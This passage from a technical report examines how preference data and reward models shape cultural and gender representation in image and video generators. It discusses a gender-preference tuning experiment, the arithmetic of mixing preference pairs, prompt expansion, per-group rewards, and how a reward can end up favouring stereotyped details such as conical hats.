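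Chang and Chen acknowledge that they did not tune a generator with their reward. For text, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* provides some evidence that a reward model's cultural accuracy matters. It tested reward models on ten cultures and found clear weaknesses. The models that did better on its benchmark also tended to do better in later cultural alignment tasks. An image study would need to establish the same link with the before-and-after comparison described in the previous section.

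### Changing what a generator draws through its preference data

Cai and colleagues followed deliberately altered preference data all the way to a tuned generator, though they studied gender in videos. They took FLUX pictures of men and women doing the same activity and built two datasets, one in which the picture of the man is always preferred and one in which the picture of the woman is. For each of 294 combinations of ethnicity and activity, they paired each of 100 pictures of men with each of 100 pictures of women. This gave each dataset 2.94 million pairs, drawn from only about 58,800 different pictures. They added 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 for variety, then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from CLIP.

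They used each reward to tune the video generator from their earlier experiments. The table compares the results with those for two existing reward models. The gap is the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the gender score.

| Reward used in tuning | Reward gap | Gender score of videos | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
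| None | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| Man-preferring | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Woman-preferring | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |

The preference data clearly changed the direction of the generator's skew, but the size of the change is harder to control. HPSv2.1 has a much smaller gap than the woman-preferring reward but reduced the share of men slightly more. Even a reward trained on data in which women were always preferred to men left men in about two-thirds of the videos. The effect also varied by ethnicity, with men in 55% of the videos of East Asian people but 70% of those of Black people.

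Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward, because the base model already drew mostly men. This fits the tuning formula given earlier, under which equal scores preserve the original split. They suggest mixing man-preferring and woman-preferring pairs until the videos are balanced. The same formula gives a rough idea of the right mixture. If women win a share q of the pairs, the Bradley-Terry gap in their favour is log(q / (1 − q)). To bring men and women into balance, this gap must equal

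β · log(base share of men / base share of women)

For a base model that draws men 90% of the time, images of women should therefore win about 55% of pairs if β is 0.1, but 75% if β is 0.5. Data that balance one generator would overcorrect another that starts with less skew or uses a smaller β. Cai and colleagues didn't use this exact objective, so developers would have to find the mixture by experiment.

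They also warn that the same method could deliberately exclude a group, and that the communities affected should help decide what fair representation means.

### Why breakfast is harder than gender

The gender experiment applied one simple rule to every prompt, but cultural preferences depend on the prompt. Noodle soup may be the better choice for a family in Hanoi and pancakes for one in Ohio, so the reward model has to learn which dish suits which place, not just to favor one dish.

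The prompt "a family having breakfast in Vietnam" also has many acceptable answers. A developer could imitate Cai and colleagues by generating 100 pictures of phở and 100 of pancakes, then having phở win all 10,000 pairs. That would probably make phở more common in the generated images, but it would teach the reward model nothing about broken rice, clam rice or a quick meal at a street stall. The dataset would look large, but every pair would record the same preference for phở over pancakes.

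Gender was also a practical choice because FLUX could draw both men and women for every activity, and software could label the videos with reasonable accuracy. A generator that can't draw clam rice can't produce the winning picture for a pair, and if the labeling software can't distinguish clam rice from other rice dishes, the researchers won't know whether tuning worked.

### Changing the prompt or the base model instead

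Some remedies don't need a new reward model. For example, the prompt expansion described earlier raised the average VIEScore on the 200 weakest *CulturalFrames* prompts by 1.1 points.

The cultural raters did not judge the new pictures. Since VIEScore agrees only weakly with them, it might give higher scores to pictures with more recognisable objects even if a local person saw no improvement. The paper doesn't specify whether VIEScore compared the new pictures with the original or the expanded prompts.

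Prompt expansion can work around a bad default. If tuning has made a generator draw pancakes unless someone asks for soup, adding "bowls of phở" to the prompt may be enough, but it won't help if the generator has lost the ability to draw phở. The result also depends on where the added details come from. A language model may add conical hats, much as the commercial systems studied by Urman and colleagues added pyramids and koalas, while a person from Hanoi might add plastic stools and a parked motorbike.

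Another option, used by a method called SCoFT, is to fine-tune the generator on pictures selected by people from the culture. This can teach the generator to draw new things, whereas reward tuning mostly changes how often it draws what it already can. Suppose it draws clam rice once in 10,000 pictures of breakfast in Huế, and the reward for clam rice is 0.5 higher than for everything else. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148, which raises the share to only 1.5%. In practice the share might not rise at all, because clam rice has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 pictures generated for training.

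A hundred photographs of clam rice would give the generator direct examples, but training on such a small collection can make the generator's pictures repetitive, especially if most of the photographs come from the same few households or restaurants. People who choose pictures to represent their culture may also prefer festival meals to ordinary weekday ones. The order of training matters too, because tuning the generator on a general preference score afterward could make clam rice rare again.

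### One averaged reward or several

People who collect preferences from different cultures must decide whether to combine them. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices is simpler and has more data, but tuning a generator with it can make nearly all images follow a preference that only a modest majority holds.

Imagine that 70% of the raters for Vietnam live in Hanoi and 30% in Ho Chi Minh City. In Hanoi, 90% prefer a picture of phở to an equally good one of broken rice, while in Ho Chi Minh City only 10% do. Overall, phở wins 66% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Under the Bradley-Terry model and the tuning formula,

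tuned odds = base odds × (0.66 / 0.34)^(1/β)

If the base model draws both dishes equally often, a β of 0.1 makes the odds about 760 to 1 in favour of phở. Almost every picture then shows phở, even though the raters were divided two to one. The proportions would match the raters' choices only if β were 1, which would also weaken the reward's useful effects, such as correcting distorted hands.

Separate rewards for Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City would avoid this. A system could use one reward for 70% of the pictures and the other for 30%, so that a set of pictures shows both dishes. But the system would still lose the less common choices within each city. When the prompt names no city, the developer must also choose the proportions. Guessing a user's group from their language or location would create another problem, since a Vietnamese speaker in California might get phở in every picture of breakfast.

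Separate rewards also need much more data. The roughly 2,300 training pairs used by Chang and Chen come to about 230 per country, and dividing each country into two regions would leave about 115 per region. A compromise is to learn a shared score and a smaller adjustment for each group:

reward for group g = shared score + adjustment for g

The shared part of the reward model can learn from everyone's choices to recognise sharp pictures and normal hands. Each group's own choices are then needed only for learning what differs between groups, such as the food. During training, a penalty on large group adjustments stops a few unusual choices from changing a group's reward too much.

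Training a separate reward for each group requires knowing who made each choice. Image datasets that record their raters' backgrounds include *CulturalFrames*, LIVS and DIVE, the dataset from *Whose View of Safety?*. But a difference in average ratings isn't enough to justify separate rewards. On pictures that both men and women had rated, Chinese men gave an average of 0.70 for matching the prompt and Chinese women 0.60. If the women were only stricter, both groups would rank the pictures in the same order, and one reward would suit both. Researchers should look for pairs of pictures that the groups rank in opposite orders.

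### How a cultural reward could teach clichés

A reward model trained on the preferences of people from a culture can still encourage stereotypes. Suppose the training pairs for Vietnam compare pictures of noodle soup, which usually also include conical hats, with pictures of pancakes, which have no hats. Vietnamese raters choose the soup pictures. These pairs don't show whether the raters liked the soup, the hats or both, so the reward model may also give higher scores to pictures with hats.

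The design of SkipCA could make this worse. Because the reward is a weighted average of patch scores, adding one high-scoring detail can raise it without improving anything else. Suppose the soup in a picture scores 0.8 with a weight of 0.6, and the table scores 0.1 with a weight of 0.4. The reward is 0.52. If the generator adds a hat that scores 0.9, and 0.3 of the weight shifts from the table to the hat, the reward rises to 0.76, although the soup and table are unchanged. The instruction to penalise stereotypes would prevent this only if the model had learned to follow it.

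The training prompts can have the same effect. Many of the *CulturalFrames* prompts are about festivals, where national costume is often correct. A reward model trained on them may learn to favor national costume in general, even in images of an ordinary breakfast.

Developers could reduce the problem by combining matched pictures, like those Cai and colleagues used, with the judgement of cultural raters. For example, two pictures could show the same family eating the same soup, with hats in only one of them. If raters in Vietnam prefer the picture without hats, their choice gives the reward model direct evidence that the hats don't help. Other pairs could change only the dish, the furniture or the view from the window. Unlike in the gender experiment, the raters would decide which picture wins, and they could mark both as acceptable.

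Some clichés would still pass this test because they show up only across many pictures, so the raters would also need to compare whole sets. They should do so again after tuning, since the tuned generator may raise its score in ways that didn't appear in the original pairs.
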